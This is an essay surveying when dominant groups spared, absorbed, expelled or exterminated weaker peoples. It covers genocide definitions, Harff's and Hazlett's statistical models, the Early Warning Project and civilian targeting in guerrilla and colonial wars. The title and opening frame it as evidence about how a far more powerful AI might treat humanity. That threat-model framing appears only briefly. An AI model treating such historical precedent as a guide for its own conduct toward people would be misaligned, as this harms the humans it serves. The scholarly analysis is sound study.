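# When dominant groups spared or destroyed weaker populations, and what that suggests about a far more powerful AI

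## What counts as sparing or destroying a people?

States, armies, settlers and empires have often had the power to decide what became of a weaker population, and they have used it in very different ways. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany tried to kill every Jew within its reach. The historian Lisa Pine, in *Genocide*, puts the number of dead at about six million. After the war, the Germans were themselves under the control of the countries they had fought. The Allies had bombed whole German cities, but from 1948 American money helped rebuild the western part of the country, and in 1949 the occupiers let a new German state form there. Expulsion, slavery, forced conversion, treaties, reservations and neglect fall between these two outcomes, and historians and social scientists have tried to work out which conditions accompanied each outcome.

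Some people who study artificial intelligence are interested in this record because they think companies may one day build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters for power. Humanity would then be the weaker party. The historical cases all involve people ruling other people, and people disagree about how well these cases apply to AI.

### The range of outcomes

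A dominant group, meaning the side able to decide the other's fate, has more choices than whether to kill. In *The Dark Side of Democracy*, the sociologist Michael Mann (2005) sorts these choices on a grid. One axis measures violence, from none to premeditated mass killing, and the other measures whether a group disappears from a community completely, partly or not at all. Violence and disappearance don't always go together. Immigrants who adopt a new language and stop using their old one may disappear as a group without anyone being hurt. Apartheid South Africa kept its African majority alive and in the country, but Mann thinks this kind of segregation may oppress people far more than the milder ways of making a group disappear. His grid leaves out rebuilding because he set out to explain ethnic cleansing, but any list of what victors have done should include it.

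| Outcome | What becomes of the weaker group | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The dominant group kills all those it can reach | Rwanda's Hutu-led government and its militias killed at least 500,000 people, mostly Tutsi, in about 100 days of 1994 |
| Expulsion | Its members survive, but somewhere else | Serbian forces drove Albanians out of Kosovo in 1999 |
| Exploitation | It stays alive for its labour, taxes or tribute | White South Africans lived off African labour under apartheid |
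| Forced absorption | Its members live on inside the stronger society and must give up their identity | Australian governments took Indigenous children from their families |
| Voluntary absorption | Its members take up the stronger society's identity for what it offers them | Breton speakers in nineteenth-century France came to see their language as a handicap for their children |
| Separation on reserved land | It keeps a remnant of territory, usually under outside control | The United States confined Native American nations to reservations |
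| Self-rule under a stronger power | It keeps its own rulers, who owe allegiance to the dominant group | Indian princes governed their own states under British supremacy until 1947 |
| Rebuilding | The victor helps to restore the defeated society | The United States occupied Japan in 1945 and then helped its economy recover |

Extermination, expulsion and forced absorption all end with a people gone from its land as a people, a result usually called elimination. The term is common in writing on settler colonialism, in which newcomers come to stay and to replace the inhabitants. Patrick Wolfe, who did much to spread the term with *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), refused to treat settler colonialism as simply a form of genocide. He pointed out that native society in Fiji managed to accommodate the invaders, though hardly unscathed.

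One population can pass through several of these outcomes within a few generations. *An antipodean genocide?* (Moses, 2000) traces such a sequence in Australia. The first governor, who sailed in 1787, carried instructions from London that the colonists should "live in kindness with" the Aboriginal inhabitants. His successors tried to absorb them. A school for Aboriginal children opened in 1814 but never had more than 20 pupils. In 1815 the governor handed out land, huts and boats, which the recipients sold before they went back to the bush. Then sheep farming spread, settlers cut Aboriginal people off from their sources of food, and some colonists came to want them dead. The removal of Aboriginal children from their families came later.

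A state can also spare some members of a people while destroying others. In the late 1980s, many Iraqi Kurds worked in the state bureaucracy and the army, and some belonged to the ruling party, while the same state was destroying the mainly rural Kurds who supported two Kurdish opposition parties. The roles can also reverse. Kosovo's Albanians, who had been driven out, came home in 1999 after NATO bombed Serbia, and then drove out Serbs.

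### What the law calls genocide

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish jurist, coined the word genocide in 1944 from the Greek for race or tribe and the Latin for killing. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) made it a crime under international law and defined it as any of five acts "committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and transferring its children by force to another group. This definition covers some policies that kill no one, but excludes even the killing of millions if the government did not intend to destroy a group of one of the four protected kinds.

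The political scientist Barbara Harff needed a definition she could use to count cases for her statistical study of what precedes such killing, *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003). She found four difficulties with this one.

The treaty gives no protection to people whom a government kills for their politics. An early draft did, but the Soviet Union and its allies rejected it. Harff uses the word politicide for the mass murder of people targeted mainly for their political opposition. Of the 37 episodes she lists between 1955 and 2001, she labels 25 as politicides only, although in 13 of those 25 the victims also shared an ethnic or other communal identity. In *Identifying Genocide and Related Forms of Mass Atrocity*, the political scientist Scott Straus (2011) explains that international judges have since found a better reason than Soviet self-interest for protecting only national,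 ethnic, racial and religious groups. People usually inherit these identities from their families, whereas they mostly choose their politics. Straus accepts that this fits the origin of the word genocide but sees no strong reason to limit the term to such groups. The killers of Indonesian Communists in 1965 sorted people into a group and set about destroying it, just as the perpetrators of genocide do to an ethnic group.

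Harff objects that "mental harm" could cover any people that lost its cohesion and identity through social and economic change, even if its members went on living. She drops the phrase and counts only acts that endanger physical survival. This makes her list cleaner but excludes most forced absorption, so statistics based on it cannot be used to estimate how often peoples came to an end that way.

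Intent is hard to prove because perpetrators rarely announce it. Rwanda's Hutu extremists were unusually open, calling Tutsi vermin and proposing to eradicate them. When perpetrators are less open, Harff infers intent from conduct: hate propaganda from the elite, repression far out of proportion to the opposition it answers, and security forces that ignore the killing of group members. Straus also looks for evidence on the ground, and compares Darfur in 2003–2005 with Kenya after its 2007 election. In Darfur, attackers poisoned wells, burned food stocks and killed women and children, and about 200,000 civilians died. In Kenya, attackers also picked out victims by ethnicity, but fewer than 2,000 people died, no central authority directed the violence, and the fight was over who would be president. According to *The Concept of Genocide and the Partial Destruction of the National Group*, no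 international court convicted anyone of genocide until 1998.

The remaining question is whether the definition should cover killers outside government. Harff holds that the treaty overlooks them, and her definition adds rebel and nationalist movements, such as the Serb nationalists who attacked Bosnian Muslims in 1992. She seems to read the treaty too harshly, since Article IV provides for punishing "private individuals" as well as rulers and officials. Straus observes, though, that in most places only a state has the organization needed for destruction on this scale.

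None of this settles how many people must die. Harff sets no minimum and counts the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran after the 1979 revolution as genocide. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the killers had targeted a "substantial" part of the group, and judged that the murder of 7,000 to 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 met that test. Researchers who study mass killing, the deliberate killing of many noncombatants for whatever reason, need a number but disagree about it. Straus cites a 2004 book by Benjamin Valentino that set the threshold at 50,000 civilian deaths in five years, and a 2008 paper by Jay Ulfelder and Valentino that lowered it to 1,000 in one year. Harff lists Burma's 1978 campaign as a genocide with 5,000 dead, which meets the lower threshold but is only a tenth of the higher one.

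The sociologist Helen Fein added an element that the treaty lacks. She defines genocide, in a passage Harff quotes, as purposeful action to destroy a collectivity physically, either directly or by preventing its members from reproducing, "sustained regardless of the surrender or lack of threat offered by the victim". The last clause tests whether the killers want obedience, because killing for that purpose has no further use once the victims obey. If they keep killing after the victims surrender, or kill people who never threatened anyone, they want something else.

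### Three routes to destruction

Fein's test covers the route most people think of first, intent to destroy. The Nazi and Rwandan governments wanted a group gone and killed its members for that reason. But this intent seldom came at the start. Mann argues that mass murder is typically a "Plan C", which leaders adopt after compromise or ordinary repression fails and then harsher repression fails too. He applies this to Hitler as well, although he finds the Nazi escalation much more determined than that of the Young Turks. These nationalists, who ruled the Ottoman Empire, turned on the Armenians in 1915 in what they took to be a desperate situation.

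Killing may also be a way to make other people submit. Conquerors massacred the people of one city so that other cities would surrender. In the Balkans during the Second World War, the German army shot 50 local civilians in reprisal when guerrillas killed a German. Mann classes the bombing of Dresden, Tokyo and Hiroshima as the same kind of killing. This kind of killer is trying to influence the survivors, who can save themselves by submitting.

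The two routes merge when a dominant group fears what its victims might do later. At his trial in 1947, Otto Ohlendorf, who had commanded an SS killing squad in the occupied Soviet Union, defended the murder of Jewish children by arguing that they would grow up to resist the people who had murdered their parents. He said the Germans had wanted permanent security, not just military security. Moses (2025), in *The Problems of Genocide Need to be Taken Seriously*, uses "permanent security" to mean the wish to remove future and imagined threats along with present ones, and argues that this wish is the real motive for mass violence against civilians. Surrendering doesn't protect a people from it, because even a child who is harmless today counts as a danger. Some Holocaust scholars resist the argument because they regard the Holocaust as unique or unprecedented, and Moses agrees that Nazi fears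 of the Jews were delusional. Tatz (2011), in *Genocide Studies*, urges the field to separate motive from intent, which helps here because a government's motive can be safety while its intent is to destroy a people.

Many weaker peoples, however, died as a by-product of policies with some other aim. Mann distinguishes mistakes, which a government gives up once it sees the result, from callous policies, whose makers do not much care who dies. He counts China's Great Leap Forward, the crash programme of 1958–62 that killed millions through famine, mainly as a mistake, but closer to a callous policy because the leaders were slow to react. In his extreme case, the first Caribbean islands that Spain colonized, virtually all the inhabitants were dead by the time the colonists had collectively realized what their presence was doing.

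Historians of Australia have long disagreed about whether such deaths can amount to genocide. *Political economy of genocide in Australia* discusses Tony Barta's view that stressing intent is comfortable for a society whose whole relationship with the original inhabitants was "a relationship of genocide", and concedes that few scholars agree with him. Moses rejected Barta's position in 2000. He argued that genocide is the murder of groups, not their manslaughter, and that most Aboriginal deaths came from disease, hunger and other effects that nobody had planned. But he also found that this unplanned destruction could become deliberate. Where Aboriginal resistance threatened the sheep economy, settlers called for extermination and governments were prepared to consider it. By 2025 he saw the concept of genocide itself as a problem, because it leaves out the civilians who die as supposed by-products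 of war. In similar arguments over Xinjiang, Myanmar, Ukraine and Gaza, accusers try to prove genocide and the accused governments reply that they face a threat.

The cause of death matters more than whether the deaths legally count as genocide when we ask which peoples survived. A weaker group may die out because the dominant group is indifferent to it, even without hatred, and a count of genocides will not include it.

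### What the record leaves out

The winning side wrote most of the evidence. Colonists in Australia reported that Aboriginal people had "melted away", a phrase that does not mention anyone killing them. Denial can last for generations. Pine notes that Turkish governments still reject the word genocide for the deaths of an estimated one million Armenians.

Peoples that disappeared left few documents or none, so Mann can say only that ethnic cleansing was "probably" common among the small groups of prehistory. Successful absorption also erases evidence, because after enough time neither side may remember it as the removal of a people. Mann's example is the Welsh, who are proud of the Welshness they have kept and think less about what they lost. Straus states that perpetrators never achieve total destruction, which is true of the large peoples in the twentieth-century cases he discusses but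 much less certain for small ones. Australia in 1788 held several hundred distinct peoples, and a historian who treats them as a single nation will record a decline and miss that some of them ceased to exist. Moses writes that if Aboriginal colonizers had exterminated the Slovenians, no European scholar would accept that it was an isolated incident because the other Europeans were spared.

Researchers also tend to study cases where destruction happened and pay far less attention to negative cases, where it looked likely but did not happen, although these are much more numerous. Mann cites an estimate by James Fearon and David Laitin that serious ethnic violence broke out in fewer than one per cent of Africa's multiethnic settings. Researchers who study only genocides cannot tell which of their features were just as common where no genocide happened. Mann added a chapter on India and Indonesia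 for this reason, and Harff compared 35 state crises that led to genocide or politicide with 91 that did not.

Death tolls are often wide ranges. Harff gives one to three million for Pakistan's war against Bengali nationalists in 1971 and 50,000 to 400,000 for Uganda under Idi Amin, and admits that some of her figures are "little more than guesses". Her list also omits colonies, countries with fewer than 500,000 people, and killings by private groups without government involvement, so it excludes Angola under Portuguese rule in 1961–62 and the Aché Indians of Paraguay. These limits are sensible for a study of failing states, but they remove many of the most unequal encounters. Her figures are therefore strongest on governments that attacked people inside their own borders during civil war or collapse.

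## What precedes mass killing by governments?

Harff counted 37 genocides and politicides in the late twentieth century, starting from 1955. All but one began during or just after an ethnic war, a revolution or the collapse of a regime. The exception was Syria's attack on the Muslim Brotherhood in 1981–82, when the government faced a rebellion too small to count as a war in her data. But more than 90 other crises of the same kind did not lead to mass murder, and in 2003 Harff set out to find what was different about the ones that did.

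The CIA had commissioned the work in 1998, after President Clinton called for a way to give early warning of genocide. Harff used a method from medicine, in which researchers compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. She studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or a rival authority committed genocide or politicide, and the other 91 served as the comparison. (The number is 35 and not 37 because she merged two episodes in Uganda, and two in Pakistan, that came less than two years apart.) Because every country in the study was already in crisis, she could ask why mass murder happened in Rwanda and Sudan but not in Liberia or Nigeria, rather than just finding that countries in crisis are more dangerous than stable ones.

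### Six conditions and their arithmetic

Harff used logistic regression, which estimates how much each condition multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other conditions stay the same. She tried many conditions and kept six.

| Condition | What Harff compared | Odds ratio | Probability of genocide or politicide with this condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political upheaval | A high against a low total of war and regime crisis over the previous 15 years | 1.70 | .047 |
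| Prior genocide | An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 against none | 3.39 | .090 |
| Exclusionary ideology | A ruling elite that holds one against an elite that doesn't | 2.55 | .069 |
| Autocracy | Autocracies against partial or full democracies | 3.50 | .090 |
| Minority elite | Leaders drawn mainly from an ethnic minority against leaders who represent most or all groups | 2.56 | .069 |
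| Low trade openness | A low against a high share of exports and imports in the economy | 2.58 | .070 |

An odds ratio of 3.50 means that autocracy multiplies the odds of genocide, not its probability, by 3.50. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. For a country in crisis with none of the six conditions, the model gives a probability of .028, so the odds are .028 divided by .972, or about .029. Autocracy raises these odds to about .10. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, which here is .10 divided by 1.10, or about .09. This agrees with Harff's table, which labels .090 as the resulting probability, but not with her text, which describes it as the increase in probability.

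Each condition alone adds only a few percentage points, but the odds ratios multiply. The product of all six is about 340, which raises the starting odds of .029 to nearly 10 to 1, or a probability of about .90. Harff puts the 95 per cent confidence interval at .66 to .98. Iraq was the only country on her 2001 list with all six conditions. Most countries in crisis fall in between. A country with high upheaval and low trade, such as India or Colombia at the time, has a probability of .11. The probability rises to .30 if the country is also an autocracy, to .52 if it also has a minority elite, and to .79 if it has a past genocide as well.

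### Why these conditions might matter

Upheaval could lead to killing because leaders who have fought for years feel more threatened and will go to greater extremes, and because disorder gives them the opportunity. A past genocide could make another more likely because an army that once used mass killing to deal with a challenge may do so again. It could also matter because killers rarely destroy the whole group they attack, so the same group is still there in the next crisis. Iraq's Kurds, Rwanda's Tutsi and the southern Sudanese each appear twice on Harff's list.

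Harff defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. She counted strict Marxist-Leninist governments, Islamic states under Shari'a law, the rigid anticommunists who ran Taiwan and South Korea until the 1980s, believers in ethnic superiority such as the rulers of apartheid South Africa, and strict secular nationalists such as Turkey's. Harff worries that such beliefs can single out people who pose no obvious threat. The Khmer Rouge, the Communist movement that took over Cambodia in 1975, attacked the Cham, a Muslim minority, although the Cham were no danger to it. Straus has since studied a narrower set of beliefs, the founding ideas about whom a country belongs to.

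Harff already knew which governments had killed when she classified their beliefs, so hindsight may have influenced her. But it probably doesn't explain the whole result, because an independent team repeated the coding. Also, several governments she classified as exclusionary, including those of Bhutan and East Germany, committed none of the genocides on her list.

Autocrats have fewer institutions to stop them. Full democracies rarely collapse into crises of this kind, so the comparison is largely between autocracies and partial democracies. Elected governments have also committed mass murder. In 1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement, came close to defeating Sri Lanka's government, which then let the army act as it saw fit. Death squads killed young people across the poor rural areas where the JVP had most of its support. Harff estimates that between 13,000 and 30,000 people died. The killings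 had stopped by January 1990, when the JVP's leadership was gone and its supporters were too frightened to act. She also points to nineteenth-century Australia and the United States, where white majorities had democratic institutions and an ideology that justified destroying the Indigenous population. Elections did little to protect people whom voters did not regard as members of their society. David Cingranelli and Skip Mark, who keep a database of atrocities, make a similar point about the present in FlaglerLive's *Atrocities Are Not Limited to Autocratic Countries*.

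Harff found that ethnic diversity by itself did not predict mass killing. The risk was no greater in countries with several large groups, or for small minorities in otherwise uniform countries. Active discrimination against a minority helps to predict which countries will have an ethnic war, but was little help in predicting which wars would end in mass murder. Similarly, poverty, which she measured by infant mortality, makes crises more likely but does not affect the odds of mass murder once a crisis has begun. The only ethnic measure that stayed in her model was whether an ethnic minority ruled.

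Trade had the strongest statistical support of the six. Harff argues that leaders of isolated countries expect to get away with killing, whereas leaders of trading countries have something to lose. If that fully explained the result, membership in international organizations should have protected people too, but it didn't. Trade may also be a proxy for something else, such as a government that follows rules and has the money to manage a crisis without violence. The regression can't separate these explanations.

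### How well the six conditions sorted the past

Harff treated any crisis with a score of .25 or more as a predicted genocide. She correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and politicides (74 per cent) and 66 of the 91 other crises (73 per cent). Predicting "no genocide" every time would have been right almost as often, in 72 per cent of all the crises, but would have missed all 35 genocides. Harff missed nine and had 25 false alarms.

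The nine cases the model missed were Sudan in 1956, Iraq in 1963, Uganda and the Philippines in 1972, Chile in 1973, Afghanistan in 1978, El Salvador in 1980, Sri Lanka in 1989 and Yugoslavia in 1992. Harff attributes five of these errors to timing. In Sudan, Afghanistan and El Salvador, she had dated the episode from the start of the conflict, but the mass killing came later. Chile and the Philippines counted as democracies because she used data from the year before the killing, when Augusto Pinochet had not yet overthrown Chile's elected president and Ferdinand Marcos had not yet declared martial law. If these five count as successes, the model's accuracy on genocides rises to 89 per cent. Counting them that way seems generous, at least for Chile and the Philippines. An analyst in 1972 could not have known that Chile would be a dictatorship a year later, and that change was a large part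 of what the model needed to predict.

Some of the false alarms may have been cases where genocide was likely but was prevented. The model rated Indonesia as high risk when the Suharto government fell in the late 1990s, and no new genocide followed. Harff thinks there would have been one in East Timor after the 1999 independence vote without international intervention. A warning counts as a false alarm even when intervention is the reason no genocide happened.

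### Hazlett's reassessment

Groups that campaign against genocide soon built watch lists around the six conditions. In *New Lessons Learned* (2011), Chad Hazlett examined what the model was estimating and concluded that it would have to be changed before anyone could use it to forecast.

He objected to the timing of Harff's data. Where a genocide happened, she used data from the year just before it. For other crises, she used a single reading from near the start. An analyst facing a new crisis can't follow this rule without already knowing whether and when a genocide will begin. Read as yearly risks, Harff's probabilities would also predict about eight times too many genocides, because genocide began in 28 per cent of her observations but in fewer than 3.5 per cent of the years that countries spent in crisis. Nor did her data test whether the model could distinguish a quiet year in a crisis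 from the year before the killing started in the same country. The figures of .09 and .90 are therefore useful for comparing countries, but they aren't the chance that a particular government will start killing next year.

Hazlett repaired the model by taking all the data from the year before each crisis began, which an analyst would have. The model then predicted whether a genocide would occur at some point in the crisis. Two of the six conditions were no longer distinguishable from chance. The odds ratio for prior genocide fell from 3.39 to about 1.8, and the one for a minority elite fell from 2.56 to about 1.6. Exclusionary ideology and autocracy became stronger predictors, with odds ratios of about 3.7 and 4.6. Trade openness remained a strong predictor and upheaval a weaker one. Removing the two failed conditions did not change the number of genocides the model identified, which was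 27 of 33.

The two that failed also had the weakest statistical support in 2003. But Hazlett doesn't conclude that past killing is irrelevant. The data start in 1955, so a country with no recorded genocide may have come through earlier crises without one, or may have had no crises. His result undermines Harff's claim that diversity becomes dangerous when a minority rules. It doesn't affect her other finding, and the many measures of ethnic division he tried did not predict genocide either.

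He also reported two misprints in Harff's table. He was right that the figure for autocracy should be 3.40, which she gives elsewhere for the same model, though this hardly changes the arithmetic. He seems to have misunderstood the figure for upheaval, which he changed from 1.70 to 1.05. The lower figure is the effect of one extra point on a scale from 0 to 46. Harff explains in a note that her 1.70 compares a country whose score is higher than three quarters of the others with one whose score is higher than only a quarter of them.

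Hazlett then built his own model on the idea that threatened governments use genocide as a strategy against challengers. This idea fits other researchers' finding that mass killing is more common in guerrilla wars. His example is Darfur, where the Sudanese government gave militias weapons, salaries and land to attack the communities behind a rebellion. Alex de Waal called this "counter-insurgency on the cheap". Hazlett kept ideology, regime type and trade, and added whether the crisis began with a war, iron and steel production (a rough measure of state strength), army size and limits on the ruler's power. He found that weaker states were more likely to commit genocide. A large army raised the risk where the ruler faced few limits and lowered it where the limits were substantial.

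This version identified 30 of the 33 genocides, and two thirds of the crises it flagged led to genocide. With nine terms and only 33 genocides, some of that accuracy could be luck. To check, Hazlett repeatedly set aside 18 crises at random, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the outcomes of those 18. His predictions still identified 76 per cent of the genocides, although he had already seen most of those crises when he chose the terms.

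Predicting the year was much harder. With a low threshold for raising an alarm, Hazlett's model could identify 56 per cent of genocides in the year before they began, but about four in five alarms were false. Some false alarms were merely too early, as in Iraq, which the model flagged every year from 1980 until the killing of the Kurds in 1988. Of Harff's six conditions, only exclusionary ideology still clearly helped predict genocide in this yearly model, where it raised the risk from about 0.8 to 2.1 per cent. Autocracy no longer helped predict genocide, although limits on the ruler's power did.

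Hazlett also found that the yearly risk in a typical crisis had fallen from about 3 per cent in the mid-1970s to less than 0.5 per cent in the 2000s, which none of his variables explained. He took this as good news, but it may not have lasted. Millet News' *Study warns world entering new era of escalating violence* (2026) reports that the Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, and found a dramatic increase in attacks on civilians. The count doesn't contradict Hazlett's finding, because he measured the risk within each crisis and not the number of crises, but more crises mean more chances for a government to start killing.

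### The Early Warning Project

Researchers at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College have ranked countries by their risk of mass killing every year since 2014. They use a broader outcome than Harff's. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as one in which armed groups, either government or rebel, deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year and target them as members of some group. The project ranks every independent state with more than 500,000 people, whether or not it is in crisis.

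The researchers use more than 30 facts about each country, with records going back to 1960, to identify which countries today most resemble those where a mass killing followed within a year or two. They use logistic regression, as Harff did, but add a penalty that shrinks the weight of each variable and drops those that add little. This makes the model less likely to fit coincidences in the historical data.

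Most of the estimated risks are small. In the Early Warning Project's 2024–25 assessment, the average country had a 1.6 per cent chance of a new mass killing over two years, or between two and three new episodes across 168 countries. Only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan were above 10 per cent. The December 2025 edition, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, ranks Burma first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* gives India's risk as 7.5 per cent by the end of 2026, so at most three of the 168 countries had a higher risk. Burma, Chad and Sudan rank high for *additional* killing. Burma already had three mass killings under way at the end of 2023, and its score is the risk that a new group will start killing or that the current killers will target a different group.

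A past mass killing and a recent coup are among the main reasons for the highest scores, and infant mortality contributes to Chad's. These results are compatible with those of Hazlett, who found that past genocide had no predictive value, and Harff, who found the same for infant mortality, because both were studying which crises lead to mass killing. A model that also covers peaceful countries must predict where crises will happen too, and poverty and past violence are good predictors of that. The project's variables include neither trade openness nor Harff's measure of ideology, so its rankings can't be used to test her results on those two.

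The researchers tested the model by building it on earlier years and applying it to later ones. About two thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing were in the top 30, compared with about 18 per cent if the 30 had been picked at random. The other third were lower on the list. Only one or two countries have a new mass killing in a typical year, so nearly all of the 30 will not have one in any given year.

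The early results were encouraging. A member of the project said in The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had ranked among the highest risks before mass killings began there, but warned that it was too soon to grade the forecasts. A more recent forecast also looks like a success. The December 2025 list ranked Iran 15th, and Cingranelli and Mark report that Iranian security forces killed thousands of people during several days of protests in January 2026. These killings meet the project's definition only if the dead count as members of a targeted group.

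The Early Warning Project acknowledges some odd results in its risk ranking. Small adjustments to the model moved South Sudan from 86th to 18th in one year, although the facts about the country had hardly changed. A year later it was out of the top 30. In Burkina Faso, Islamist groups had been carrying out a mass killing since 2019, but the project did not classify it as one until 2024, and the country's rank then rose from 29th to 6th. If researchers can take five years to recognize a mass killing, they will also be slow to learn which of their forecasts were wrong.

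### Conquest is outside the data

These models identify countries where killing is more likely, but they don't show why governments kill. For example, the Early Warning Project notes that countries are at higher risk if they have not accepted one of the protocols to an international agreement on civil and political rights, but that is no reason to expect that signing it would save lives. Harff goes further. She calls her six conditions causal factors and suggests that more trade and more democratic institutions would make mass murder less likely. She may be right, but her comparison can't establish this, because countries that trade a lot differ from isolated ones in many other ways.

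The statistics also describe countries rather than the groups within them. Harff's 2001 list includes groups that might be targeted, but she identified them by reading about each country because the six conditions don't show which groups are at risk. The models therefore can't explain why the same government destroys one weak group and leaves another alone.

These studies leave out almost all conquest. Harff set aside two of the four kinds of genocide that Helen Fein distinguishes: rulers attacking peoples who resist imperial rule, and settlers or governments destroying Indigenous peoples who resist the taking of their land. She did so because nearly all the cases since 1955 were of the other kinds, in which new rulers try to purify a society or a government retaliates against a rebellion. The Early Warning Project leaves out killing across borders because its researchers can't forecast it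 as reliably, so it doesn't count Russia's killing of civilians in Ukraine. Nearly all of Harff's killers were in a struggle for control of their own country, and many were afraid of losing it. We can't learn from her comparison what a dominant group does when the people in its power have no means of fighting back.

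## Did being harmless protect the weak?

One common view is that dominant groups kill when they feel threatened, so a people that threatens nobody should be safe. Another is that they abuse whoever can't hit back, which would make such a people an easy target. Researchers have tested the effect of threat in guerrilla and colonial wars, but the clearest evidence on harmlessness comes from individual cases, including a Pacific people who had given up killing.

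### Attacking the civilians behind a rebellion

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 to find out why some led to mass killing, defined as at least 50,000 deaths within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. The title refers to Mao Zedong's saying that guerrillas live among the people as fish live in water.

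Guerrillas often depend on nearby villages for food, shelter, information and recruits. Government soldiers have trouble finding them and can't easily tell a fighter from a farmer, but they can find the villages. An army that can't catch the guerrillas may therefore attack the people who feed them, even if it has no wish to destroy those people as a group. Valentino and his co-authors also compared guerrilla wars with one another and found that mass killing was much more likely where local people gave the guerrillas a lot of active support, or where the rebellion was a major military threat to the government.

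Armies have also tried to isolate guerrillas by moving villagers. According to the World Peace Foundation's *From the Colonial War Handbooks*, the British official Sir Harold Briggs launched "Operation Starvation" in Malaya in 1951, which strictly controlled food and forced villagers to relocate. Colonel Roger Trinquier, who advised French forces in Vietnam and Algeria, wanted to remove anything that could help guerrillas survive.

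Researchers disagree about whether guerrilla wars are the most dangerous kind for civilians. *Varieties of civil war and mass killing* (Krcmaric, 2018) points out that a government fighting guerrillas needs help from civilians, which gives it a reason to protect them, while regular armies can be very deadly to civilians in their path. Using newer data on how rebels fought, Krcmaric found that mass killing was more likely to begin in conventional civil wars than in guerrilla ones. This casts doubt on the claim that guerrilla wars are the most dangerous kind, but a strong guerrilla movement could still put its supporters in more danger than a weak one.

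It is also not clear that killing civilians fails as a strategy. Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, observes that governments have sometimes defeated rebellions with indiscriminate violence, although many experts on guerrilla war believe it drives people to the rebels. He uses Britain's war against the Boers of South Africa in 1899–1902 to study when it can work. If it sometimes works, a commander who cares only about winning has less reason to avoid it.

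Another problem is that researchers know little about violence in the countryside, where guerrillas mostly fight. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, criticizes a book by Valentino on these grounds. The book presents Guatemala and Afghanistan as cases where a serious threat led to extreme violence. Valentino relied on histories by other writers, and Kalyvas argues that most such writers are city people who saw little of the war. In his own research in Greece, Kalyvas found massacres that no history had recorded. Such gaps could exaggerate the effect of threat, since a massacre in a minor rebellion is probably less likely to be recorded than one in a major war.

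The threat explanation accounts less well for killings where there are no guerrillas. Van der Maat (2020), in *Genocidal Consolidation*, calculates that in roughly 40 per cent of episodes of mass violence, governments attacked people in areas they already controlled securely. The Khmer Rouge had thoroughly defeated Cambodia's previous government before it began four years of mass killing. Van der Maat thinks leaders in this position often fear rivals inside their own regime. Killing an outside group rewards some of the leader's supporters. It also forces local officials to take part or refuse, so the leader learns which officials are loyal to a rival and can weaken that rival before removing him. In van der Maat's data for 1950–2004, this kind of violence is closely connected with purges of the elite.

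*Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (van der Maat, 2024) asks how rulers present defenceless victims as a threat to everyone's existence, and argues that mass killing is a rational response to rivalry within the elite, not a product of ideology. This seems too strong, because rivalry may explain why a leader wants a victim but not why he picks the Tutsi or the Cham. In 2020, van der Maat accepted that ideology can supply the targets. If he is right about the rivalry, though, a minority can't make itself safe by being harmless, because the leader is afraid of his rivals.

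There is also evidence that avoiding violence helps. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) found that governments were less likely to respond with mass killing to nonviolent uprisings than to violent ones, even though nonviolent uprisings often demand that repressive rulers share power or resign. Rulers who don't fear for their lives have less reason to hold on at any cost, and soldiers may disobey an order to attack unarmed people. But nonviolent protesters can be powerful. They have toppled many brutal governments, partly because a government depends on the obedience of its own soldiers and people. A foreign army usually has fewer ties to the people it faces.

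### Why colonial armies targeted civilians

Colonial powers were usually far better armed than the peoples they fought, and they attacked civilians more often than states did in wars with each other. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, collected 193 cases of a state taking part in a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. Five wars count more than once because colonial powers fought side by side in them. He included wars that European states and other great powers fought outside Europe against peoples without a recognized state, if the two sides together lost at least 1,000 lives.

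Colonial powers targeted civilians in 76 per cent of these cases, whereas 31 per cent of states in interstate wars did so. MacDonald counts a state as targeting civilians if it killed or tried to kill noncombatants as a strategy, for instance by systematically burning villages or destroying crops. Colonial armies burned villages in 72 per cent of the cases and destroyed food in 45 per cent. Mass killing, with the same threshold of 50,000 deaths, occurred in 12 per cent of the cases, about twice the rate for interstate wars.

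Downes had earlier found that only 29 per cent of colonial powers targeted civilians, in a sample of 84 cases. MacDonald suspects that his own figure, 76 per cent, is higher because his sample is larger and because recent histories have uncovered abuses in wars once seen as restrained, such as the British campaign against the Arab revolt in Palestine in 1936. That is plausible, but such a large difference also suggests that the figures depend heavily on which histories a researcher reads.

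MacDonald then asked which colonial wars were worst for civilians. He used logistic regression, controlling for the colonial power's war aims, type of government and military strength, among other things. The odds ratios in this table were calculated from the coefficients and standard errors he published.

| Condition | Increase in the probability that the colonial power targets civilians | Odds ratio (95 per cent confidence interval) |
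|---|---|---|
| The colonized people fought mainly as guerrillas | 18 percentage points | 7.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| The colonial power saw them as a different race | 46 percentage points | 7.4 (1.5 to 37) |
| Settlers made up more than 0.5 per cent of the colony's population | 61 percentage points | 19 (5 to 75) |
| The colonial power governed through local intermediaries | 34 percentage points | 4.8 (1.7 to 14) |

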